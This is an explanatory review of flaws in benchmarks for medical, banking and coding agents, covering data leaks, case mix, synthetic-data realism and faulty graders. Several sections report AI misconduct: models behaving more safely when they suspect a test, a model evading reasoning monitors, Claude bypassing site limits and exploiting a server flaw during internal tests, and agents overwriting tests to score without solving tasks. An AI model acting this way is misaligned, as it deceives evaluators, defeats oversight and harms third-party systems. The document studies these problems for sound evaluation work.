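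*SayDo* (2026), a November test of models that control simulated robots, suggests that factors other than appearance affect whether models suspect a test. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect an evaluation in 19% of episodes that needed only one reply and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the setting was simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

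DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of the suspicious episodes, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it showed awareness of being tested and 39% of those in which it didn't. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed awareness. If awareness caused all of the difference for DeepSeek and the model recognised a fifth of its tests, a developer would measure an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%. If it recognised every test, the developer would measure 24% and badly underestimate the danger.

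Awareness may not be the cause. An obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, even if the suspicion had no effect on its behaviour. SayDo found that awareness had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour in an evaluation might be to refuse to pour a liquid, then decided that it was probably expected to pour it, and did so.

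Newer models may recognise more tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes awareness harder to measure, because researchers often look for it in what a model writes. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning them.

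In September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should interpret an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, because that absence does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A developer could test whether placeholder data changes an agent's behaviour, without relying on the model's written reasoning, by giving the agent the same requests in two versions of a simulated clinic, one with placeholder names and addresses and the other with realistic ones. If the agent leaked patient data equally often in both, the placeholders would probably not be distorting the result. If it leaked more in the realistic version, the developer should distrust the better score from the placeholder version. But equal results would not rule out evaluation awareness, because an agent that recognised both versions as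 tests could behave equally well in both.

### Closed environments and the live web

A closed environment, in which the agent can reach only what the developer has put there, prevents web searches for answers and keeps the agent's mistakes inside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows why this containment matters. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

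Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Read-only web access would have stopped agents from submitting the form, but not necessarily from using the shortened links, because an agent can use those just to read a page. Shortened links could also get past a blocklist of benchmark sites if the software checks only the address the agent requests and not where it leads.

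Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, after investigating earlier security incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A test clinic with invented patients and live web access could encourage this mistake, because an agent that correctly recognises the patients as fake might assume the websites are fake too.

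Developers also need to check that a closed environment is actually closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of records from its recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its isolation software, Anthropic found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find that models had used configuration errors, though none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic has since added a classifier that ends the task and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

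The main drawback of a closed environment is that the agent never deals with the live web, where pages change, contradict one another and fail to load. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends a compromise: having all agents search the same isolated collection of sources. This also makes their scores easier to compare, because results on the live web change from day to day. Such a collection, like the guidelines in CliniCARE-Bench, would suit many simulated clinics and banks, whose agents work mostly with internal records.

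Agents that do open-ended research, like those in FinCosmos, are harder to test this way. If they need the live web, unpublished cases are the safest choice because the answers are not online. The developer still has to supervise the run as it happens, since nobody can take back a form once a government office has received it.

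## When test data do not resemble the real work

An agent that gets unpublished cases and has no web access can neither remember the answers nor look them up. Its score can still be a poor guide to how it would do in a hospital or a bank. The mix of cases in the test may differ from the mix in real work, or real cases may be harder than test cases of the same kind.

### Case mix

The case mix matters because agents make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. If *p* is the real frequency of one type of case and *e* is the agent's error rate on that type, the expected error rate in use is the sum of their products over all *n* types:

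expected error = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

Suppose an agent mishandles 10% of patients with new symptoms and 30% of patients with long-term conditions. On a test with 90 patients with new symptoms and 10 with long-term conditions, it makes 12 errors, a rate of 12%. In a practice where 40% of patients have long-term conditions, the expected error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%.

A developer who knows the real frequencies can make this correction without rerunning the test. It works only if the test has enough cases of each type and those cases are about as hard as real ones. It can't help with types the test leaves out, such as the failed companies missing from a backtest's list of today's largest stocks.

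Fraud is a more extreme example because it is rare. Suppose an agent catches 95% of fraudulent payments and clears 95% of honest ones. The table shows the agent's *precision*, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, in a balanced test and in a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent.

| | Balanced test | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Frauds caught | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
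| Honest payments flagged | 25 of 500 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

The agent is equally good in both columns, with an overall error rate of 5%. But the bank's staff would have to investigate about 54 alarms for every fraud they found.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, a system that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), which tests language models on four fraud datasets, treats accuracy as uninformative for this reason and keeps each dataset's original fraud ratio in its samples of 8,000 payments. But at a rate of one in a thousand, a sample of that size would contain only about eight frauds, too few to measure how many an agent catches.

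A balanced test measures the catch rate better, but it needs far more honest payments to measure false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, the agent in the table must flag no more than about one honest payment in a thousand. An agent that flags none of the 500 honest payments in the balanced test could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, and at that rate only one alarm in seven at the bank would be real.

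### The patients in health benchmarks

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) compared the case mix of six publicly available health benchmarks with US data on visits to doctors' offices. They used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 questions like those patients ask, and two physicians found 97% of the labels in a sample reasonable.

| Reason for the question or visit | Benchmark questions | Office visits |
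|---|---|---|
| Long-term conditions | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

New symptoms are about as common in the benchmarks as in doctors' offices, but long-term care and prevention are much rarer in the benchmarks. Another 29.3% of the benchmark questions ask for general health information. Office visits are a better comparison for an agent that works in a clinic than for a chatbot, because people might see a doctor about their blood pressure and ask a chatbot about a rash.

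Rajkomar and colleagues did not examine whether models do worse on the neglected types of question, and the benchmarks contain too few of those questions to tell. If a model were equally good at every type, the mix of questions would not affect the error rate in the formula.

Few tests include the frequencies that the formula needs, but the set of cases in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) does. The researchers sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million contacts with Germany's medical on-call service over a year and used software to group similar ones. They then produced one case for each of 514 groups and weighted it by the size of its group. The groups cover 48,400 contacts, so if a triage tool underestimates the urgency of a case with a weight of 300, the error represents about 0.6% of those contacts.

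However, choosing one case per group distorted the mix. Women made up 57% of the sampled contacts but 71% of the weighted cases. If 57 of 100 people with similar back pain are women, the group's single case will probably be a woman with a weight of 100, which leaves the 43 men unrepresented. Similarly, the share of people who could safely wait more than a day fell from 14.0% to 7.7%, because they were usually a minority in their group.

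The lack of men in the test data matters little for the triage software that Seidel and colleagues used. When they switched the recorded sex in cases that could apply to either sex, the software's advice changed in only three. Another tool might react differently.

### Exam cases and clinical records

Reweighting cannot correct for cases that are too easy. An exam question has one intended answer. Its writer selects the facts that lead to that answer, usually describes a typical patient, and leaves few gaps. For example, the invented woman with high calcium has a kidney stone and a hormone result that fits the diagnosis, and she takes no medicines.

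In a real chart, a patient's calcium result might be two years old and appear among notes about her knee. Her doctors might never have measured her parathyroid hormone, and she might take a water pill that can also raise calcium. Her doctor would have to decide what to do next before knowing the diagnosis.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how exam questions differ from real clinical notes. They matched each MedQA question with ten notes from a large academic medical centre. Each note had the same diagnosis or drug in the doctor's assessment and plan. The notes contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, including irrelevant ones, and more often concerned treatment.

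The study tested seven models, all of them now old. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 ranked sixth on the exam and first on the real cases, with 54% and 48%. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it was right on 29% of the matching real cases, compared with 28% overall. Its exam answers were therefore almost no help in predicting whether it could handle a patient with the same condition.

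The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The real cases had no answer options, and in CRAFT-MD, removing the options was enough to sharply lower GPT-4's score. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes. Two patients who share a diagnosis may have little else in common, so some of the matches may have been poor.

In *ClinBench-HPB* (2025), a test on diseases of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas, commercial models did well on exam questions and much worse on 337 real cases. The real cases, unlike the exam questions, require open-ended answers, which could also explain the drop. But the format can't explain why the models did especially badly on complex hospital inpatients, because all the real cases are open-ended.

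The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that Hager and colleagues ran models on 2,400 real patient cases and found that the results depended on how much information the models received and in what order. In an exam question, the author has already decided both.

Test data can also include facts that real systems rarely record. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud test for agents that spend money, reports that only 0.47% of real payment records include a session identifier. A fraud detector that relied on this identifier could do well in a test and fail in use. The developers scored every detector twice, once with its history restarting at each session and once with the history linked by the agent's identifier, which real records always include. The scores were nearly identical, so these detectors did not depend on session identifiers.

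### Checks that miss unrealistic data

Generated records can instead be emptier than real ones. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) examines a test for agents that find overdue care and write to patients about it. To create the data, staff acting as clinicians worked through planned scenarios for patients generated by Synthea in a demonstration record system. Each row covers one patient and one measure, such as a yearly HbA1c test.

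The developers already had usefulness checks, which grade what a model writes from the data, for example on whether it invents or omits something harmful. For the data to pass, the lowest grade must be at least 0.90. The original data passed, although 39% of patients had no row with a usable result.

Bazgir and colleagues of Oracle Health made two repaired versions. In repair A, they used fixed rules to turn some missing results into usable ones, add dates and supporting facts, and rewrite repetitive descriptions of the measures. The software then no longer produced some of its earlier recommendations, so in repair B they reworded 16 of the descriptions to recover them. They also made a deliberately unrealistic control version, which filled in far more gaps but kept the repetitive descriptions. The table compares the original and these three versions with a group of real patients.

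| Data | Patient–measure pairs without evidence | Rows with a usable result | Patients with no usable row | Descriptions starting with one of the three commonest words | Lowest usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 100% | 0.925 |
| Repair A | 72.2% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.950 |
| Repair B | 72.2% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.975 |
| Unrealistic control | 59.4% | 33.4% | 0.04% | 100% | 0.917 |
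| Real patients | 67.0% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 100% | not tested |

All four versions passed, including the control, so the checks could not detect unrealistic data. One patient's record suggests why. In the original data, she had no HbA1c result or dates, and the software suggested that she ask her doctor about an HbA1c test to stay up to date with her diabetes care. After the repairs added a result and a full set of dates, the software suggested the same test to monitor her diabetes, and a grader would accept either message.

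A second group of checks, which covered date errors as well as harmful inventions, did distinguish the versions. The model failed on 6 of 23 rows with the original data, 13 of 21 with the control, and 10 of 22 with repair B, even though repair B had the best grade on the main checks. The samples are small, but these results are a reason not to rely on one kind of check.

The repairs also made the data less like the real patients. On the researchers' overall measure, the average difference from the real group rose from 9.70 to 30.69. The table shows two of the reasons. Nearly a third of the real patients also had no usable row, and the real descriptions were as repetitive as those in the original data.

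Bazgir and colleagues treat realism and closeness to this group of patients as separate goals. But a measure of realism that improves as data become less like real data probably measures something else, such as how much information an agent has to work with. This group may still be unusual, and fuller records may test some skills better. The original generated records were already too complete. Race was unknown for 65% of the real patients and language for 64%, while the generated records had far fewer such gaps.

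### A generated bank and a real one

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, had an unusually good opportunity to compare generated data with real data. SynthCorp is a Google platform that simulates business events, such as sales and policy changes, and derives a company's databases and documents from them. One of its companies is a bank with 200 clients, simulated for 120 days. The bank's database has the same layout as a public collection of about a million transactions from a Czech bank in the 1990s, and the simulator had no access to that data.

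| Measure | Real bank | Generated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions at weekends | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Amounts in round hundreds | 24.7% | 22.7% |
| Median transactions per account in 30 days | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of transactions from the busiest fifth of accounts | 37% | 29% |
| Very large amounts (99th percentile) relative to the median | 21.6 times | 15.8 times |
| Daily account balances that add up | 100% | 92.3% |

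The first few rows are close, but the generated bank has fewer very active accounts and fewer very large payments. The transaction types differ more, and 44% of the generated transactions would need a different type to match the real bank. Much of that difference is reasonable, because the generated bank uses modern codes in which card payments are routine, while card withdrawals were rare in the 1990s. The balances would be a fault in any decade, because a monthly payroll event took its starting balances from a table that was out of date compared with the list of transactions.

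Zhang and colleagues argue that realistic values "matter very little" for data integration, in which an agent combines information from several tables and documents. The tables must join correctly, and the columns must match their descriptions. In one task, the agent ranks the bank's districts by "net deposit inflow". It must find the definition in a codebook, exclude loans and interest, and keep transfers that have no code. If the generator doubled every amount, the same query would still produce the right ranking.

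The test results support this argument. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 65% of the banking questions correctly when it had only the database layout, and 88.5% when it could also search the documents and run queries step by step. Most of the difficulty it overcame was in finding the bank's rules, and realistic payment amounts would not have changed that.

The argument holds when an answer follows from stated rules and the agent never has to judge whether a value is normal. It fails for fraud detection, because an agent looking for theft in this bank would find wrong balances on about 8% of account-days and might reasonably report them, although nobody had stolen anything. It also fails when an agent has to predict how customers will behave. Zhang and colleagues accept that realistic values would matter more if simulations guided business decisions, such as how to run marketing campaigns.

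They are less convincing about tasks where the agent looks for patterns, such as whether weekend discounts bring more people into a café. They say that realism is secondary here as well, because the simulator plants the effect for the agent to find. But a real café may offer its discount on a holiday weekend, when more people would have come anyway. A test with only the planted effect can't show whether an agent would distinguish the effect of the discount from that of the holiday.

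### Why matching averages is not enough

A generated dataset can match the real averages and still be wrong about how often facts occur together. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers reset a password in a given week and 5% add a new payee. A generator that draws the two separately will give both to 0.1% of customers. But customers who buy a new phone may do both at once, so the true share could be 1%. An agent that treats the combination as a sign of theft would raise ten times as many alarms at the bank as in the test.

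Errors like this are common in generated data. In SynthCorp's six smaller companies, the programs broke 6.2% of the links that their own specifications required between columns, rows or tables, for example by drawing related values separately. Checking the totals would not reveal the bank's wrong balances either, because every account's final balance equals the sum of its transactions. In the Synthea study, the repaired HbA1c record seems to contradict itself, because it shows a test result from the day the test was due but marks the measure as not achieved. Seidel and colleagues warn that their representative cases may combine features that rarely occur together in real patients.

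Averages also reveal little about rare events. The German triage cases leave out 20 of the 121 symptoms the software records. Each occurs in fewer than 0.5% of contacts, so their absence hardly changes any average, but it could hide a dangerous weakness. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested five open models on real hospital notes from patients with rare diseases and found that the models identified the disease much less often than earlier reports had suggested. The researchers attribute this more to how the models ranked possible diseases than to missing facts, because the notes usually contained at least one known feature of the right disease. That is weak evidence, since one feature, such as tiredness, may fit hundreds of diseases.

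Test data can have realistic daily totals but unrealistic timestamps. SynthCorp's largest coffee chain has a believable number of sales per day, but from the eighth day onwards at least 82% of each day's receipts are timestamped 06:00. An agent could still add up the revenue correctly from these receipts, but could not use them to plan staff shifts.

Real work also changes over time, and the frequencies in the formula change with it. Seidel and colleagues used a full year of contacts to account for the seasons. A mix taken from one January would include too much flu for July, and one taken before a new kind of fraud appeared would omit that fraud.

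### Stress tests and real-world rates

For some purposes, a realistic mix of situations would make a worse test. A stress test needs many dangerous situations to show whether an agent fails in them, while an estimate of how often the agent will fail in real use needs situations at their real frequencies. Fewer than 0.7% of the questions that Rajkomar and colleagues examined involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. If that were the true frequency, a test of 1,000 realistic questions would contain about seven such questions at most.

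*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a stress test for agents that handle bank customers' calls. A language model plays a criminal, who may pose as a customer, invent an emergency, or change tactics after a failed attempt. Pai and Xian wrote all 107 scenarios by hand. In some, the caller fails only one condition, for example by requesting a cash-machine limit $10 above the maximum. A model removed giveaways such as an account named "acct_mule".

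Four agents withstood between 49% and 65% of the attacks in FraudBench. Because every scored scenario is an attack, these rates do not measure the share of all calls on which a bank would lose money. If one call in a thousand were an attack and the agent failed to stop 40% of attacks, attacks would succeed on 0.04% of calls. That estimate assumes that real criminals resemble the simulated ones. FraudBench also cannot measure how often an agent would wrongly turn away honest customers.

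A good result on a stress test is equally hard to turn into a rate for ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures, the harmful requests were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The paper concludes that a model's clean record on such prompts is not evidence about ordinary use unless someone can justify a link between the two. It leaves open whether the prompts resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

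A test can also be unrepresentative without being a good stress test. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) takes its cases from textbooks, so its mix of cases reflects teaching needs more than the patients a general clinic sees. It contains few patients in acute crisis, such as those with a definite plan for suicide, so it would reveal little about how a model handles them.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting published scores by how often each kind of question arises in real use, where those frequencies are available, and reporting scores on deliberately unusual questions separately. A developer could combine the two using an estimate of how often the unusual questions arise. For a simulated clinic, the developer would publish the error rate and number of cases for each type of patient, so that each hospital could weight the results by its own mix of patients.

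Even a test set that matches the real frequency of each type of fraud can mislead, because criminals choose their methods. The four agents in FraudBench were most commonly weak on cases involving money mules, who move stolen money through their own accounts, and customers who make false claims. If criminals discovered that a bank's agent had these weaknesses, such attacks would become more frequent, and a test based on last year's mix of cases would underestimate the losses.

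## Whether public questions can be altered or audited into safe use

Weighting can correct the case mix of a public question set, but it doesn't help if a model has already been trained on the answers. Some researchers therefore alter the questions, keep some of them private and check for leaks, instead of reusing public questions unchanged or giving them up. Each measure blocks some leaks and misses others, and none corrects a faulty answer key.

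### Changing the words

Rewording a question makes it harder for a browsing agent to find and stops a model from completing the text from memory. But the facts stay the same, so a model that has memorised the case of the woman with a calcium of 11.6 can still match it to a new description. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a large drop in accuracy on reworded questions as a sign of memorisation. A small drop is harder to interpret, because a model that matches both versions to the memorised case will do well on both. Hiding company names in a replayed market has the same weakness, because the price movements are unchanged.

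Converting a question into a simulated clinic always removes the answer choices, so a model can't use a remembered letter or guess among four options. But a model that remembers the answer itself, such as "primary hyperparathyroidism", can still give it. Models also do much worse without choices for reasons unrelated to memory, so the size of the drop in accuracy is little evidence about leaks.

### Changing a fact and the answer

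A more effective alteration changes a fact that determines the answer. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a medical agent that searches guidelines and research abstracts before it answers. One case is a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years ago and takes nothing to lower his blood sugar. His eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, is 72, which is only slightly low. The correct treatment is metformin, a common first drug for diabetes, with empagliflozin, which also lowers the risk of dying from heart disease.

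Suppose a developer lowers the eGFR to 25. Metformin becomes unsafe because the kidneys clear it too slowly, and empagliflozin no longer lowers blood sugar much. A better choice is a drug such as semaglutide, which lowers blood sugar and protects the heart even when the kidneys work poorly. An agent that repeats the published answer would prescribe a drug that could harm the patient.

The developer has to change more than the eGFR. The man's creatinine must rise from about 1.15 to 2.8 mg/dL to match, and his chart needs a similar result from a few months earlier. Without that earlier result, the kidney failure might be sudden, and the right first step would be to find its cause. US prescribing information still allows empagliflozin for heart protection down to an eGFR of 20, so the grader should be changed to accept semaglutide with or without empagliflozin and fail any answer that includes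 metformin. A doctor should check all of this, so reusing the question saves less than it otherwise would.

A wrong answer to the altered case does not prove that the model was reciting. It may have overlooked the eGFR, and prescribing for patients with poor kidney function is harder. To check whether editing alone lowers the score, the developer could make a version with an eGFR of 65, for which the original answer still holds. New cases involving poor kidney function would show how often the model wrongly prescribes metformin when it has no published case to remember.

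When some questions are altered, a program can work out the new answer. The case generator in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) picks a medical formula or scoring table, fills in a patient's values and produces a case with a checkable result. But there is no formula for choosing between metformin and semaglutide. The invented bank case is easier to alter. If the unknown phone is the customer's own and she confirms the three payments, the right action changes from blocking the payments to releasing them, and a program can update every record to match.

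### New questions on the same topics

Developers can also leave a public question alone and follow it with new ones. *JudgeAgent* tested this by deliberately training three small models on the test questions of MedQA and of MultiHop-RAG, whose questions each draw on several news articles. GPT-4.1 then wrote follow-up questions in three rounds. It picked out the main topics of a few original questions, collected passages on related topics from the benchmark's reference texts, and used them to write new questions and answers. The table shows how many percentage points the training raised or lowered each model's accuracy.

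| Model | MedQA questions | Follow-ups to MedQA | MultiHop-RAG questions | Follow-ups to MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +20 | −4 to −2 | +40 | +1 |
| Mistral 7B | +5 | −7 to −5 | +33 | −6 to −5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +8 | 0 | +43 | +3 to +6 |

The training raised scores on the leaked questions by up to 43 points, but on the follow-ups by at most 6. This is good evidence that new questions on the same topics can expose a leak, but much weaker evidence about a simulated clinic, where the agent must still give the original diagnosis.

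The method may also have hidden some of the gain from memory. JudgeAgent normally gives harder follow-up questions to a model that does well on the original ones. If it did so here, the trained models faced harder follow-ups than the untrained ones. The training also seems to have made Mistral worse in general, which could mask a small gain.

Researchers can go further and write a new benchmark to the same specification. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers did this for one existing benchmark. This approach loses the main advantage of reuse, since someone has to write and check every question again.

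### Looking for leaked text

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that developers put in a benchmark's files so that AI companies can remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included a document that contained it. But a revision site that copies a question is unlikely to copy the string, and adding one to MedQA now would not mark the copies already online.

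A password can keep benchmark files away from programs that collect training data, but it may not protect them from the agent taking the test. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without solving any tasks.

Overlap checks compare test questions with training data, often by counting the eight-word sequences they share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating a question as suspicious if matches cover more than 80% of it. These checks catch copied questions but miss lightly reworded ones. Changing only the seventh and fourteenth words of a 20-word sentence breaks all 13 of its eight-word sequences. The checks also require access to the training data. Without it, researchers can test whether a question is suspiciously predictable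 to a model, but *Autonomous Research Agents* describes such methods as noisy and contested.

### The audit of MedAgent-R1

Chen, Zhang and Cai combined several checks for overlap between training and test data. They built MedAgent-R1 by further training Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested it on four medical question sets. The overlap in eight-word sequences between the test questions and the first-stage training data was 0.08% to 0.24%, below the 0.3% they treat as negligible. They also looked for pairs of questions with similar meanings, which can catch rewording. Of the 12 pairs they found, they judged that eight shared only stock phrases and removed the other four from training.

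Physicians then wrote 100 new questions. The agent scored 73.0% on these, compared with an average of 75.1% on the four benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Cai conclude from this that memorisation did not inflate the benchmark scores.

The sample is too small for that conclusion. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the agent's true accuracy on such questions could be between 64% and 82%. The result is therefore consistent with no inflation or with inflation of 11 points, about three times the rough estimate of 3.6 points for medical questions. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 1,900 questions. The new questions also cover guideline changes from 2025, so they may not be as hard as the old ones.

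The overlap figures cover only the data that Chen, Zhang and Cai used for further training, so they don't show whether Qwen2.5's original training data included the test questions. The agent can also search more than 36 million PubMed abstracts, so it may find the source of a PubMedQA question while answering it.

Another of their experiments shows how much an agent can answer without its search results. They trained a second version of the agent by rewarding only correct answers, then replaced its search results with irrelevant ones. Its accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 69.4%, so it was evidently relying on what it already knew, which could be medical knowledge, remembered questions or both.

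### Separating training from testing

Test items can also leak through training environments built from public questions. The survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes two main kinds of training environment for medical agents: repurposed benchmarks, and simulations in which a language model plays a patient or colleague.

Many question sets come with separate training and test questions. MedQA has about 11,400 for training and 1,270 for testing, according to a comparison in *MedAgentGym* (2025), a paper on a training environment for biomedical programming tasks. Chen, Zhang and Cai drew their questions from the training parts of MedQA and MedMCQA and from an artificial part of PubMedQA. They used 50,000 questions to generate example runs and a separate 12,000 for reinforcement learning. They did not train on questions from the fourth benchmark, the medical part of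 MMLU.

Other benchmarks have no training set. MedAgentBench has only its 300 test tasks, so a developer who trains an agent on them needs a different test to evaluate it. Even when the training and test sets share no questions, both often draw on the same exams, so an agent can learn the examiners' habits in training and benefit from them on the test.

Developers can also misuse test questions without training on them. As a demonstration, *Medmarks* trained a small model on three medical datasets for 500 steps and scored it every 10 steps on up to 300 questions from each test set. Scoring doesn't teach the model anything, but if a developer scores 50 versions of a model this way and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score will be luck.

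Private items avoid some of these problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a general overview, says benchmarks commonly have a public set for quick experiments and a private one to prevent contamination. But a private set is safe only if its source is private too. If a developer converts 200 MedQA questions into simulated patients and keeps 100 of the patients secret, the original questions and answers are still online.

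Private items also become less reliable with use, partly because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Bean and colleagues warn that when developers keep trying to improve on the same benchmark, their methods gradually become specialised for it, which has much the same effect as a leak.

### Leaked fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, shows why a developer has to check the grader as well as the questions. In each task, an agent gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. The agent succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

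OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leaked solutions as one reason. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task questioning versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

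The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. In one task, a fix could pass only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.

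Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse. An agent that has never seen the original fix will usually fail a test like this, while one that remembers the function's name can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it mentioned a required setting that the task description did not specify. The same could happen in a simulated clinic. If the grader in the calcium case accepted only "primary hyperparathyroidism", it would fail an agent that named the adenoma causing the condition and pass one that remembered the answer key.

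OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks, in which AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

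The newer tasks had leaked less, but some still had faulty tests or descriptions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so an agent that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This is plausible because some tests check too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed most faults of this kind, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct fix.

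### What developers should report

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults and disclose the ones they can't fix. Under its 13 items on reporting, developers should publish the data and grading software, take measures against contamination and plan to update the tasks. The checklist's website, from the UIUC Kang Lab, gives a private test set as an example of a measure against contamination. Developers should also estimate how much any known flaws change the scores, report statistical significance, and include results for people and for a trivial agent. Running a trivial agent would have revealed the flaw in the airline test, where empty responses scored 38%.

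The checklist can uncover serious errors. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, they found that the grader counted one type of attack as successful whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, even if the database had never run it. The error inflated scores by 32.5 points.

An audit's findings depend on how closely the assessors look. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and none met every reporting item. They gave SWE-bench Verified no credit for preventing contamination, updating its tasks or reporting statistical significance. They did give it credit for having solvable tasks, because the tasks came from real problems that programmers had fixed. OpenAI's engineers later worked through individual tasks, which takes far longer than reading a benchmark's description, and found many that were extremely difficult or impossible to pass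 as written.

In their review, Bean and colleagues would rather developers collected new data than reused a benchmark. They recommend that anyone who does reuse one should name the source, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, explain their changes and compare results on the old and new versions. They also recommend testing for leaks, keeping some items private and checking whether the source material appears in common training data.

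Bean and colleagues also ask for sample sizes and margins of error, which would help readers judge audits as well as benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With a margin of error next to MedAgent-R1's 73.0%, readers could have seen that 100 new questions were too few to rule out inflation.
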